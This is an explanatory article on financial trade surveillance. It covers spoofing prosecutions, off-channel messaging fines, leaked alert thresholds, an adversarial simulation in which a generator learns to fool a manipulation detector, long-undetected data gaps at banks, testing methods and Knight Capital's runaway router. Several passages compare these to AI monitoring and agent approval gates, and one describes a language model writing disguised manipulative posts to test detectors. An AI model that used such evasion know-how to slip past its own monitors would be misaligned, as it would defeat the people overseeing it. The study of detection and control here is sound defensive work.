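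Even with all this, the jury reported a deadlock after a week of deliberation. Two days later it convicted both men of spoofing, fraud and attempted price manipulation but acquitted them of conspiracy. An analyst with 20 minutes for an alert and no confessions from the trader's colleagues can't expect to settle intent, but she can establish that there is enough reason to look further and make sure the firm keeps the messages.

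JPMorgan had several chances to do this. The CFTC lists alerts from the bank's surveillance, inquiries from the exchange group CME and the CFTC itself, and allegations by one of the bank's traders. CME had started investigating Smith after a complaint from another market participant.

The bank later hired hundreds of compliance officers and revised how it monitored trades and messages, according to the Justice Department's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million* (2020). It also began independently testing alerts, including those that analysts had not escalated, which directly addresses the problem of alerts being closed too hastily. These improvements helped persuade prosecutors that the bank didn't need an outside monitor, but its surveillance still had failures involving billions of trades, as Johnson pointed out in 2024.

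A surveillance team can build the prosecutors' comparison into its alerts. Suppose that 5% of a market maker's buy orders and 6% of her sell orders trade over a month. In each of a manipulator's episodes, 80% of his orders trade on one side and 0.2% on the other, and the sides swap from one episode to the next. Both traders cancel many orders, but only the manipulator has such a large gap between the orders he wants to trade and the ones he doesn't. The team has to calculate the figures for each episode, because his buying and selling may look balanced over the whole month. He can narrow the gap by letting more of his misleading orders trade, but then he ends up with contracts he doesn't want.

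### Private messages

A firm can search only the messages it has. US financial firms must keep records of their employees' business communications, but many employees used WhatsApp, Signal or personal email instead. Regulators call these off-channel communications. In January 2015, Pustelnik, who worked for Lek while secretly helping to control Avalon, accepted a permanent ban from working for any FINRA member firm rather than hand over emails from his personal account.

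The big penalties began in December 2021, when JPMorgan paid $200 million for failing to monitor employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage, according to Finance Magnates. Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo each paid the same amount, and Bank of America paid $225 million, according to Banking Dive.

Compliance Week puts the combined SEC and CFTC penalties at nearly $3.6 billion, while the Miami Herald's *The texting crackdown Wall Street executives should fear most* gives roughly $3.2 billion. The totals probably differ because they cover different dates and agencies.

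The SEC has since turned against this campaign. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called the crackdown "not the way a regulator should act", according to Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025). In its enforcement results for the previous financial year, published in April 2026, the SEC complained that such cases had "identified no direct investor harm". It also criticised them for relying on novel legal theories, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

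Several firms that had already settled asked the SEC for the better terms that later firms had negotiated, but it refused, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The CFTC has continued to bring some cases, with smaller penalties. One was against BNY, which had already paid the SEC $40 million in 2024 over similar allegations.

The SEC's point about harm is weaker than it sounds, because if a trader arranged a manipulation over WhatsApp and his employer kept no copy, the messages that would have shown the harm are missing. But firms were penalized for not keeping records, which doesn't show that their employees were hiding misconduct. Many employees probably used WhatsApp because their clients did.

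Firms that settled had to hire independent consultants to review their record-keeping and how they dealt with employees who broke the rules. A surveillance team can also look for clues in the messages it has, including obvious ones like "Call me on WhatsApp." A trader who used to send 200 recorded messages a day and now sends 40 may have moved his conversations elsewhere, or he may just have a quieter job. Neither check would find two people who never used a recorded channel.

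People can also stay on a recorded channel and avoid the words that trigger alerts. *Hide-and-Shill* (2025) tests this with promotional posts about cryptocurrencies. A language model wrote 1,000 manipulative posts without the usual keywords, for instance using "portfolio rebalancing" to mean "buy". A detector based on sentiment missed 58.8% of them, while the paper's own system, which can interpret disguised meanings, missed 10.8%. The lower miss rate is encouraging for surveillance teams, but the posts all came from the same model and were written for strangers to understand. Two traders who have agreed on a private code don't need anyone else to understand it, so software that reads only their messages would have much less evidence of what they mean.

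### Known thresholds

In February 2013 Lek introduced a control meant to prevent layering. It compared the number of buy and sell orders a trader had placed and blocked further orders on one side when the difference reached 10. One of Lek's officers had wanted Pustelnik to "test drive" it, and said he would gladly raise the threshold if Avalon could explain why its strategy wasn't layering. Avalon's traders complained that the control was costing them money. Within two weeks Lek had raised the threshold for Avalon's main account to 100. After Fayyer reassured the traders that they could carry on, there were hundreds of thousands more instances of layering.

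The control's second weakness was that it worked only if the trader entered his orders in a particular sequence. Nine months earlier, a man who would soon lead a group of Avalon traders had emailed Sam Lek a description of layering with the orders in the opposite sequence. So the people the control was meant to stop knew its threshold, had a say in setting it, and already used a method it didn't cover.

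Few firms tell traders their surveillance thresholds, and traders can't look them up in the EU and UK rules, which leave the numbers to each firm. Regulators and firms say little in public about whether to keep thresholds secret or how often to change them. Settlements sometimes disclose a firm's old settings, such as the one-minute limit that FINRA found too narrow, but the firm has presumably changed them by then.

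How easily traders can learn a threshold also depends on what happens when they cross it. If a control blocks an order, the trader notices immediately and can work out roughly where the limit is. If an alert goes only to the compliance team, he learns nothing until someone asks him about it, and then he doesn't know which of his orders prompted the question. Thresholds are still hard to keep secret from insiders. Nowak ran the desk whose trades JPMorgan was supposed to be checking, and Pustelnik worked for both the broker and its customer at the same time.

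A team can make a leaked threshold less useful by varying it. In the layering example, the manipulator was permanently safe from the 50% threshold once he cut his share of the sell orders to 46%. If the team instead picks a random threshold between 30% and 60% each day, his 46% will be above it on about 53% of days. If he manipulates on ten days, his chance of never triggering an alert is about 1 in 2,000.

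The honest market maker, whose share was 37.5%, now triggers a false alert on a quarter of the days when she trades the same way. The firm may also have trouble explaining to a regulator why it flagged a pattern on Tuesday and ignored it on Wednesday. It could avoid some of these problems by keeping the threshold at 50% and reviewing a random sample of the cases just below it, as NASD did with SONAR's near misses.

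Some indirect evidence suggests that secrecy helps. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, simulated a market that hid part of its order book. Spoofers could probe for the hidden part, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains. However, traders might find a hidden alert threshold much easier or harder to guess than a hidden price.

### A simulated contest between a manipulator and a detector

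Wang and Wellman, in *Market Manipulation* (2020), went further by letting a manipulator and a detector adapt to each other. They used a simulated market because there are too few known examples of real manipulation to learn from. Before it adapts, the manipulator buys shares, places large buy orders just below the best bid to create the impression of demand, and sells once other traders have pushed the price up. Half of the time it does the reverse. The other traders in the simulation learn from the order book, so misleading orders change what they are willing to pay.

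The contest proceeds in rounds:

1. A neural network, the detector, learns to tell the manipulator's orders from those of an honest market maker.
2. A second network, the generator, learns to alter the manipulator's orders so that the detector mistakes them for the market maker's.
3. The detector trains again, this time on the altered orders as well as the earlier ones, and the generator has to beat the new version.

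The generator could evade detection perfectly by copying the market maker, but then it would no longer manipulate anything. Wang and Wellman therefore gave it two aims. Let x be the original sequence of orders, x′ the altered one, and D(x′) the detector's estimate of the probability that x′ comes from the manipulator. The generator tries to minimise, on average,

−log(1 − D(x′)) + λ × (squared difference between x and x′)

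The first term penalizes looking suspicious. It is about 2.3 if the detector is 90% sure that the orders are manipulative and 0.1 if it is 10% sure. The second term penalizes departing from the original plan, and λ, which Wang and Wellman set to 1, sets its weight.

They then put the altered orders back into the same simulated markets to measure how much the orders still moved prices and how much they earned. A control strategy bought and sold the same way as the manipulator but placed no misleading orders.

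| Strategy | Average profit | Remaining effect on prices | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manipulation | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First adaptation | 362 | 50% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| No misleading orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

Avoiding detection made the manipulation less profitable. The original misleading orders added 87 to the profit of 324 that the manipulator could have made without them. After the first adaptation they added only 38, and after the second and third the manipulator earned slightly less than if it had traded honestly, although the last two differences weren't statistically significant. The 22% effect on prices that remained in the third round is also smaller than it looks, because the measure counts any movement in the wrong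 direction as zero. Chance alone therefore makes the average positive, and the honest market maker scored 15%.

The profits fell because the manipulator had to behave more and more like a market maker. It placed smaller orders, spread them over more prices and kept its buying and selling roughly balanced, which weakened its false signal. It also traded by accident much more often. The original manipulator's misleading orders never traded, but by the third round it averaged 0.59 trades each time it came to the market during the manipulation. JPMorgan's traders would have faced the same problem if they had tried to make their two fill rates look alike.

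A real manipulator might do better than the generator, which tried to stay close to its original orders rather than to make money. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer adaptation might keep more of the manipulation's effect. But the generator could practise against the exact detector it had to beat, and a trader who has to guess what the compliance team is looking for would find evasion harder. The simulation also started with a program written to manipulate, so it doesn't cover algorithms that learn to manipulate unprompted.

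The detector had two advantages that real surveillance teams lack. It had to recognise only one kind of honest trader, whereas a real market has thousands of them with different habits, many of which would cause false alerts. It also received plenty of correctly labelled examples of each new method as soon as the manipulator invented it. The perfect scores in the last column depend on those examples. Without them, the previous detector caught fewer than 1 in 100 of the altered sequences. A real team would have to find some of the new manipulation by other means before it could retrain its detector.

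## Why do surveillance systems fail for years without anyone noticing?

A surveillance system can't detect manipulation in orders it never receives. Even a system that receives every order can miss manipulation if someone forgot to switch on its news feed or made a mistake in its rules. These faults can last for years, partly because the people who review alerts see only what the system has flagged.

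### Orders that never arrived

From 2014 to 2021, JPMorgan's surveillance missed more than 99% of the bank's order messages on one US futures exchange, or billions of messages, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024). The bank started using an outside company's system to check futures trading in about 2014 but never configured some of the data feeds properly. Most of the missing messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets a client send orders straight to an exchange using its broker's membership.

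JPMorgan could have found the gap through its quarterly reconciliation, which compared the records its surveillance system had received with the records of what took place. But the bank left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges, because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. An exchange's record of its own orders may well be the most accurate one available, but the bank may still not receive all of it.

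JPMorgan discovered the problem in June 2021, while connecting a new exchange. It then reviewed its surveillance worldwide and found gaps of varying sizes on at least 30 trading venues. Nobody had noticed earlier because a surveillance system can't raise an alert about an order it never receives. An AI monitor likewise can't flag an agent's run if it never receives the record of that run. Nine months before the discovery, when JPMorgan settled the spoofing case against its metals and Treasury desks, it had told the CFTC that its systems covered trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank says it didn't know about the gaps at the time.

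Three US regulators imposed penalties on JPMorgan in 2024 that add up to about $548.2 million, but the bank paid only about $448.2 million. In March, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed $250 million and the Federal Reserve (2024) imposed about $98.2 million. In May, the CFTC imposed $200 million but let the bank subtract $50 million for its payment to each of the other two regulators, so the CFTC received $100 million. Johnson notes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve didn't let JPMorgan reduce their penalties in the same way.

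In InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance*, the bank says it had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients in the data it had missed. Its review was still unfinished two months after the March fines, when the CFTC gave it 120 days to complete the work and report any misconduct. The OCC (2024) also required the bank to seek its approval before connecting to new venues. The OCC lifted its order in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

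The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes a similar gap at an unnamed firm, Firm C. Some of its clients connected directly to a trading venue, and the firm believed that its surveillance system received a daily feed of their orders. The system didn't receive those orders for several years, but it kept raising alerts on the firm's other business, which may have convinced staff that everything was connected. The FCA has found similar gaps at other firms.

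A surveillance gap at Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a small London broker, lasted only four months, but the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the firm overlooked it. Dinosaur sold contracts for difference, which are bets on a share's price that don't require owning the share. In June 2024 it introduced a system that let clients place orders directly in the market, rather than through the firm by phone, email or chat. The firm hadn't made anyone responsible for connecting the new system to its surveillance.

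Over the next four months, the number of trades rose by 45% and the number of alerts fell by 42%, so alerts per trade fell by 60% (0.58 ÷ 1.45 = 0.4). Each monthly report to Dinosaur's board gave the number of alerts without earlier months' figures for comparison, so nothing in it looked wrong.

The firm also missed a more direct clue in August, when the FCA told it that its transaction reports contained errors, including times that read 00:00:00. Dinosaur traced the errors to the new order system and corrected them within weeks, but didn't discover that the same system wasn't sending orders to surveillance. It learned this in September, when the FCA asked why it hadn't reported two clients. They had bought contracts on a company's shares a week before news of a takeover and made almost £1.6 million between them.

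Dinosaur connected the systems in October. The following July it ran the missed trades through a new surveillance system, which raised 2,916 alerts on 2,194 trades. The new settings must have been very broad to raise more than one alert per trade, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of how much misconduct the firm had missed. Still, the review led Dinosaur to send the FCA several late STORs. The firm paid a fine of £338,000 and closed this part of its business.

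### Missing inputs

Another firm in *Market Watch 79*, Firm A, bought a surveillance system whose insider-dealing alert required both a large price movement and a news story. Nobody activated the news feed, so the system couldn't raise any insider-dealing alerts for more than three years. The firm didn't do the testing that would have revealed this, and it found out when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that it hadn't reported.

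A complete absence of insider-dealing alerts should be easy to notice, but people who expect such dealing to be rare may take it as good news. Suppose a firm of this size would normally get two of these alerts a month, arriving at random. The chance of a month with none is then about 14% (e^−2), and of three such months in a row about 0.25% (e^−6). Someone who tracked each type of alert separately would therefore have had good reason to check the system within a few months, while the total across all types might have looked normal.

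Dinosaur also had a faulty news feed, but its board knew about it. Compliance reported in December 2023 that the system was missing news stories, and repeated this every month until June 2024. The firm asked its supplier to fix the fault, and when that failed it looked for a new supplier. The replacement went live in April 2025, 16 months after the first report. In the meantime, Dinosaur relied largely on its brokers to spot insider dealing. In one case, its staff misread the date of a news story and concluded that a client had traded after the news, when he had traded before it.

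Other firms have left out whole alerts or whole types of security. Velocity Clearing, the broker with millions of unread alerts, had a module for detecting prearranged trades, in which the buyer and seller agree beforehand to trade with each other. The module was off from December 2019 through December 2022, even though other brokers had asked about more than 40 of Velocity's customers. When the firm turned it on, it quickly raised more than 10,000 alerts, and nobody reviewed them. According to Morrison Foerster, Velocity failed to enable the module, but according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*, the firm disabled it. These are different failures, but a test of the alert would have revealed either.

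Goldman Sachs omitted warrants, rights, units and some shares traded outside exchanges from nine automated surveillance reports, including those for wash trades. Some omissions lasted more than 12 years, according to Compliance Week's *Goldman Sachs fined $513K by FINRA over faulty surveillance reports*. A reader of these reports would have seen normal results for ordinary shares and might not have thought to ask about warrants.

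### Rules that don't do what their authors intended

The London bank with the corporate-bond model described earlier is Firm B in *Market Watch 79*. The bank intended the model to flag any trade made shortly before a price jump, but because of a coding mistake, the model flagged those trades only if the bank had also traded the bond on the day of the jump.

The example below uses invented dates and a threshold of 5%.

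| | Frequently traded bond | Rarely traded bond |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 June | A client buys the bond | A client buys the bond |
| Tuesday 4 June | The firm trades the bond for other clients | The firm doesn't trade the bond |
| Wednesday 5 June | The price rises by 8%, and the firm trades the bond | The price rises by 8%, but the firm doesn't trade the bond |
| Alert under the intended rule | Yes | Yes |
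| Alert under the rule as coded | Yes | No |

The two clients behaved identically, and their Monday purchases are equally suspicious. The client who bought the rarely traded bond escapes an alert because nobody else happened to trade it through the firm on Wednesday.

The mistake lasted for several years, and the model's alerts made it harder to find. The model produced a reasonable number of them, analysts thought they were good, and some led to suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs). Staff concluded that the model worked, but good alerts are evidence only of its precision and don't show what share of suspicious trading it caught (its recall).

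The number of alerts might not have looked suspicious either. Suppose 1,000 client trades come shortly before a price jump, 900 of them in bonds that the firm trades every day and 100 in bonds that it trades on one day in ten. The faulty rule raises all 900 alerts for the first group and about 10 for the second. The total is only 9% below what it should be, even though the rule misses 90% of the cases in rarely traded bonds. (The real share would probably be somewhat lower, because people trade more on days when prices jump.)

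Firm B discovered the mistake after someone on the trading floor reported a suspicion. The compliance team checked whether the model had raised an alert on the same trade, and it hadn't. Dinosaur's brokers also reported suspicions, but nobody there checked them against the alerts. The FCA thinks that this check would probably have exposed the missing orders sooner.

Some rules work exactly as written but are too narrow. One of Dinosaur's insider-dealing alerts looked back seven days, or only five working days. In early 2025 a client bought contracts over several days, sold them after news of a possible sale of the company, and made almost £3.4 million. The system raised alerts about the size of his orders, but not about insider dealing. FindKnowDo describes two affiliated US brokers where some alerts covered only trades in the same account, for the same quantity and price, and at most a few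 seconds apart, so two trades of slightly different sizes would not have triggered them.

FINRA continues to penalise firms for badly designed alerts. In April 2026, Great Point Capital, a Chicago broker, agreed to a $250,000 fine over how it monitored for orders that traders may not have intended to execute, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

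### A project marked as complete

Citigroup's London trading business hadn't even worked out what its surveillance needed to cover. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect on 3 July 2016, required firms to watch orders as well as trades, and in more products than before. The bank's surveillance team made a spreadsheet with a row for each type of abuse and a column for each product, and coloured each cell red, amber or green to show where coverage had gaps.

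The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) reports that the first version of the spreadsheet left out many kinds of manipulation because the surveillance team had read the main law but not the detailed rules that accompanied it. On 29 June 2016 the bank's product compliance team, whose approval the surveillance team thought it needed, refused to approve the analysis. A week later, the product compliance team marked the bank's project to comply with the new law as complete.

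The people responsible for the project disagreed about whether it had ever included surveillance. Senior managers saw only that the project was complete, and the board heard the same in October. When the FCA wrote in January 2017 to stress the importance of implementing such laws properly, the bank assumed the letter was about future laws.

Several people inside and outside Citigroup noticed the gaps in its surveillance. Independent reviewers reported in 2016 that the surveillance didn't cover all the risks. The bank assigned their finding to a worldwide programme set up for other reasons, even though an employee could "almost guarantee" that the programme wouldn't be extensive enough. Citigroup didn't tell the FCA that its work was incomplete until staff had sent at least four formal warnings to senior compliance managers in October and November 2017.

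The bank finished a proper analysis in January 2018. It had identified more than 900 gaps by October 2017, but cut these to about 220 after checking which risks applied to each product, and then found more. It also ranked the risks by likelihood and severity.

| Risk tier | Relevant risks | Full coverage | Partial coverage | No coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most serious) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
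| 2 | 74 | 28 | 11 | 35 |
| 3 | 148 | 49 | 12 | 87 |
| 4 | 298 | 38 | 17 | 243 |
| Tail risks | 77 | 32 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 617 | 167 | 55 | 395 |

Citigroup had covered all of the most serious risks, so the total of 395 gaps makes its surveillance look worse than it was. But it had no coverage for almost half of the second-tier risks. It also had gaps for 16 of the 33 third-tier risks in shares, where the product compliance team had thought surveillance was already good.

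The work was delayed even though the bank had budgeted for it. The bank set aside about $230,000 in 2016 and $600,000 in 2017, but spent neither amount because it hadn't finished the analysis. In 2018 it spent about $14.5 million and 181,914 staff hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. It also paid a fine of £12.6 million.

### Investigators who hadn't read the rule

At the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), the software produced useful alerts, but the people reading them didn't understand them. The exchange had to enforce a rule on short selling, which means selling shares one doesn't own, usually by borrowing them. The rule generally required the seller's broker to deliver the shares within three days. A broker that missed that deadline had to buy or borrow them before trading opened the next day.

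In 2008 CBOE moved this surveillance from one department to another. After that, it took no action against any firm as a result of its surveillance or outside complaints, according to the SEC (2013). Its investigators had no formal training and didn't understand what a failure to deliver was. SEC Actions' *SEC Fines CBOE $6 Million for Regulatory Failures*, citing the SEC's order, reports that the investigator mainly responsible for the work for about a year had only "briefly perused" the rule.

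In January 2010, for example, the surveillance programme identified 75 possible violations by one firm. The exchange wrote to the firm, and the firm's reply showed a failure to deliver in each security involved. The staff closed the file without properly reviewing the reply. The exchange's records would have shown a working alert system, letters to firms and closed cases.

The SEC found the problems because it was investigating one of CBOE's members. CBOE failed to hand over information about the firm and edited the firm's written defence. In 2013 the exchange agreed to pay $6 million without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first time the SEC had fined an exchange over how it regulated its members. A surveillance team that inspected only the software would have found little wrong with it, so retraining the investigators was at least as important as any technical repair.

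### A bank that knew

TD Bank knew for years that its system for monitoring money laundering was inadequate. Money-laundering monitoring works much like trade surveillance, except that the software searches payments instead of orders and trades.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank had no automatic monitoring for 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). It intentionally left most cheques unmonitored, along with all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that US banks use for payments such as salaries and bills. It also added no new types of alert from at least 2014 until late 2022, although it introduced new services in that time, including the payment app Zelle.

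Regulators and TD's own auditors repeatedly warned about the bank's monitoring. But senior executives enforced what staff called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets weren't supposed to grow even when profits and risks grew. TD postponed or cancelled improvements to save money. Between 2019 and 2023, three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, in some cases with help from its employees.

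In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to settle with four US authorities (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). More than $1.8 billion of this was for the Justice Department's case. JPMorgan could have closed its largest gap by checking its exchange feeds, but TD's executives had already heard what another test would have shown.

### How nine banks test their systems

In 2023 the FCA examined how nine investment banks tested their alerts for front running, in which a trader knows about a client's large order and trades before it to profit from its effect on the price. Most had formal procedures and did some kind of test every year. The rest had no formal process or only a partly formal one.

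Between them, the banks tested the alert thresholds, the logic of the rules, the computer code, and whether the data were complete and accurate. About half focused on the thresholds, and several tested these more often than the other three. But the failures at Firms A, B and C came from a missing input, a coding mistake and missing orders, respectively. Lowering the price threshold from 5% to 3% would not have helped Firm B find the client in the rarely traded bond, and Firm C could not have found its missing orders by changing any threshold.

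The law firm A&O Shearman's *Market abuse surveillance* concludes that the FCA seems satisfied that most of the banks tested their systems adequately. That reading is generous, given how many banks focused their tests on thresholds. But the FCA looked at only one type of alert at nine banks, so its findings are weak evidence about the whole industry.

### Which checks would have caught these failures?

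| Failure | How it came to light | Check that could have found it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's missing orders | The bank was connecting a new exchange | Reconciliation |
| Firm C's missing orders | The FCA doesn't say | Reconciliation |
| Dinosaur's missing orders | The FCA asked about two clients | Reconciliation |
| Firm A's missing news feed | The FCA asked about suspicious trading | Seeded test |
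| Firm B's coding mistake | Someone on the trading floor reported a suspicion | Seeded test in a rarely traded bond |
| Citigroup's unfinished analysis | Staff warned senior managers | Independent review with someone responsible for acting on it |
| CBOE's untrained investigators | The SEC investigated a member firm | Independent review of closed cases |
| TD's unmonitored payments | Auditors and regulators had known for years | None, without executives willing to pay for repairs |

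Reconciliation is the most direct way to find missing orders. If an exchange's records show that a bank sent it 4 million messages in a day, and the bank's surveillance system has 30,000, someone who knows nothing about manipulation can see that something is wrong. The bank has to reconcile each venue separately, though. If it sends 100 million messages a day in total and its surveillance system is missing all 500,000 from one small exchange, the data still looks 99.5% complete overall.

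The comparison also needs a record that didn't pass through the same feed, since otherwise both records would be missing the same data. And it works only for venues that the bank remembers to check, which is probably why the CFTC told JPMorgan's outside consultant to assess whether the bank kept a complete list of its trading venues and had effective automated reconciliation. Ian McGinley, the CFTC's head of enforcement, said he hoped the case would make clear that firms must test whether complete data from exchanges reach their surveillance systems (CFTC (2024)).

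In a seeded test, someone places a known violation in the data to see whether the system catches it. Seeded tests are an obvious way to check the logic, code and data that the FCA asks firms to consider testing, though *Market Watch 79* doesn't use the term. At Firm A, one invented purchase before a price jump and a news story would have been enough for such a test. If the system had raised no alert, the firm would have looked for the reason and found the inactive feed.

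Firm B would have had to choose its tests more carefully, because no number of tests on frequently traded bonds would have found the mistake. In the example with 1,000 trades, the rule missed 9% of them, so 20 randomly chosen tests would have had about an 85% chance (1 − 0.91^20) of finding at least one miss. The firm would have been certain to find the mistake if it had tested ten rarely traded bonds that it didn't trade on the day of the price jump.

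A test can also miss a gap in the data if it starts too far downstream. JPMorgan could have put a fake spoofing episode straight into its surveillance database and received an alert, while billions of real messages still failed to arrive. A test that starts at the exchange would have found the gap, but a bank can't send a real spoof order to a live exchange because it would mislead other traders. Instead, it can send a small, legitimate order through each route to check whether the data reaches the surveillance system, and test the rules separately with invented records.

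Regression tests repeat tests that a system has already passed, to see whether a later change has broken anything. The FCA suggests considering them even when the change is in another system, as it was at Dinosaur. But repeating old tests would not have been enough at Dinosaur, because clients' phone orders still reached the surveillance system. The firm would have had to add a test order for the new route. Regression tests would not have helped Firm A or Firm B much, because their alerts had been faulty from the start.

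In an independent review, someone who didn't build or run the system checks how it works and what people do with its alerts. Internal auditors can do this, and the FCA encourages them to. At CBOE, a reviewer who knew the short-selling rule could have found the mistake by reading a few closed files. But the reviewers at Citigroup and TD found serious problems that the banks then failed to fix. A review is of little use unless a specific person has to respond to it by a set date and has the money to do so.

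The published accounts don't mention a routine test finding any of these failures. Routine tests may still catch other faults, because a fault that a firm finds and repairs within a week seldom leads to a fine or a newsletter. The FCA says that some firms find faults within weeks. Other long-running failures probably remain undiscovered, and they may differ from the ones in the table.

### When the repair takes too long

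More checks can also slow down repairs. The FCA warns that at some firms, surveillance changes need several rounds of approval and validation, which takes significant time. It asks firms to make their testing robust, but not so burdensome that they can't fix or adjust an alert quickly.

Citigroup's product compliance team took almost 16 months, from June 2016 to October 2017, to approve the gap analysis. After that, a new alert normally needed about 12 months to go through the bank's development process, which included two sets of written requirements and a round of user testing. These steps were meant to prevent mistakes, and some probably did. But a bank that requires all of them before it fixes anything can spend more than two years with a gap its staff have already found.

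Dinosaur had the opposite problem, with no process for considering how a change in its business would affect surveillance. A firm can avoid both extremes by requiring more evidence and more approvals for changes that could hide violations than for repairs. Raising a threshold or excluding a type of trade can hide violations for years. Reconnecting a missing feed mostly risks extra false alerts, which can seriously burden reviewers but are at least visible.

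## When is an order blocked in advance instead of flagged afterwards?

Some trading mistakes can ruin a broker before anyone has time to review an alert. Firms therefore also use pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches the market. If a customer with $50,000 in her account tries to buy $5 million worth of shares, her broker's software can compare the two amounts and reject the order without any information about her motive. It can also reject an order at ten times the market price, or one from a trader who has no permission to trade that product.

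The manipulator in the layering example could pass all these checks because each of his sell orders looked ordinary on its own. The pattern appeared only after he had cancelled them, when it was too late to block them. A broker can try to block layering earlier, as Lek did by limiting the difference between buy and sell orders, but such a limit can also stop honest traders. Firms therefore mostly block errors and excessive risks in advance and look for manipulation afterwards.

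The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after Brexit, sets different deadlines for blocking orders and for flagging them. A firm must apply its pre-trade limits before an order enters the market. Alerts about algorithms that behave unexpectedly must appear within five seconds. Alerts about possible manipulation are due by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if they involve manual work.

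### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

When a customer trades through a broker's exchange membership, the broker can lose money from the customer's mistakes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, to control this risk. The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their customers'. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject duplicate orders, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

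The EU rules list similar limits on price, order value, order size and number of messages. They also require a throttle that disables an algorithm after it repeats itself a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on.

The EU's markets regulator distinguishes two kinds of limit in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't override it or get around it by splitting the order into smaller pieces. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold but lets him continue. If a firm still wants to send an order that a hard block has stopped, it may do so only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked that specific trade and a designated person has approved it. (Approval gates for AI agents, which make an agent wait for a person's permission, work in much the same way.)

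A kill switch lets a firm cancel all of its waiting orders at once, or only some of them, such as those from one algorithm. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) requires that a single decision be enough to withdraw the orders immediately, though this doesn't have to be done with a single button. The firm also has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, and a firm that stops halfway through a set of related trades may be left with a large risk.

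Exchanges have their own controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have mechanisms for managing volatility. The best-known mechanism is the circuit breaker, which pauses trading when a price moves too far too quickly. It can limit the damage from a mistake at any firm, but it also stops everyone else from trading.

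| Control | What it checks | Who controls it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order's price, size, credit or permission | Broker or trading firm | Before the order reaches the market |
| Throttle | How often an algorithm has repeated itself | Trading firm | After a set number of repetitions |
| Kill switch | Nothing, because a person decides when to use it | Trading firm | Immediately after the decision |
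| Circuit breaker | Price movements, whoever caused them | Exchange | After the price has moved |
| Real-time alert | Unexpected behaviour by an algorithm | The trader and an independent risk team | Within five seconds, but only as a warning |
| Manipulation alert | Patterns across many orders | Compliance team | By the next trading day, followed by a review |

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

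In 2012 Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty update to Knight's router cost the firm more than $460 million. The router was a program that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The code counted the shares that had traded, so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. If anyone turned Power Peg on, it would no longer know when to stop.
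2. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
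4. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had already bought or sold everything the customers wanted.
5. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too.
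6. Knight finally stopped the orders after about 45 minutes.

By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute of trading.

The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool depended on a person watching the screen, who had to know the limits because the tool didn't display them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

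Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but there was nothing wrong with the 212 customer orders. Knight needed to check the orders that came out of the router, for example by comparing them with the orders that had gone in. An automatic limit on the firm's total positions would also have helped, even if nobody had known about Power Peg. If the positions grew steadily, a limit of $500 million would have stopped the router in less than four minutes.

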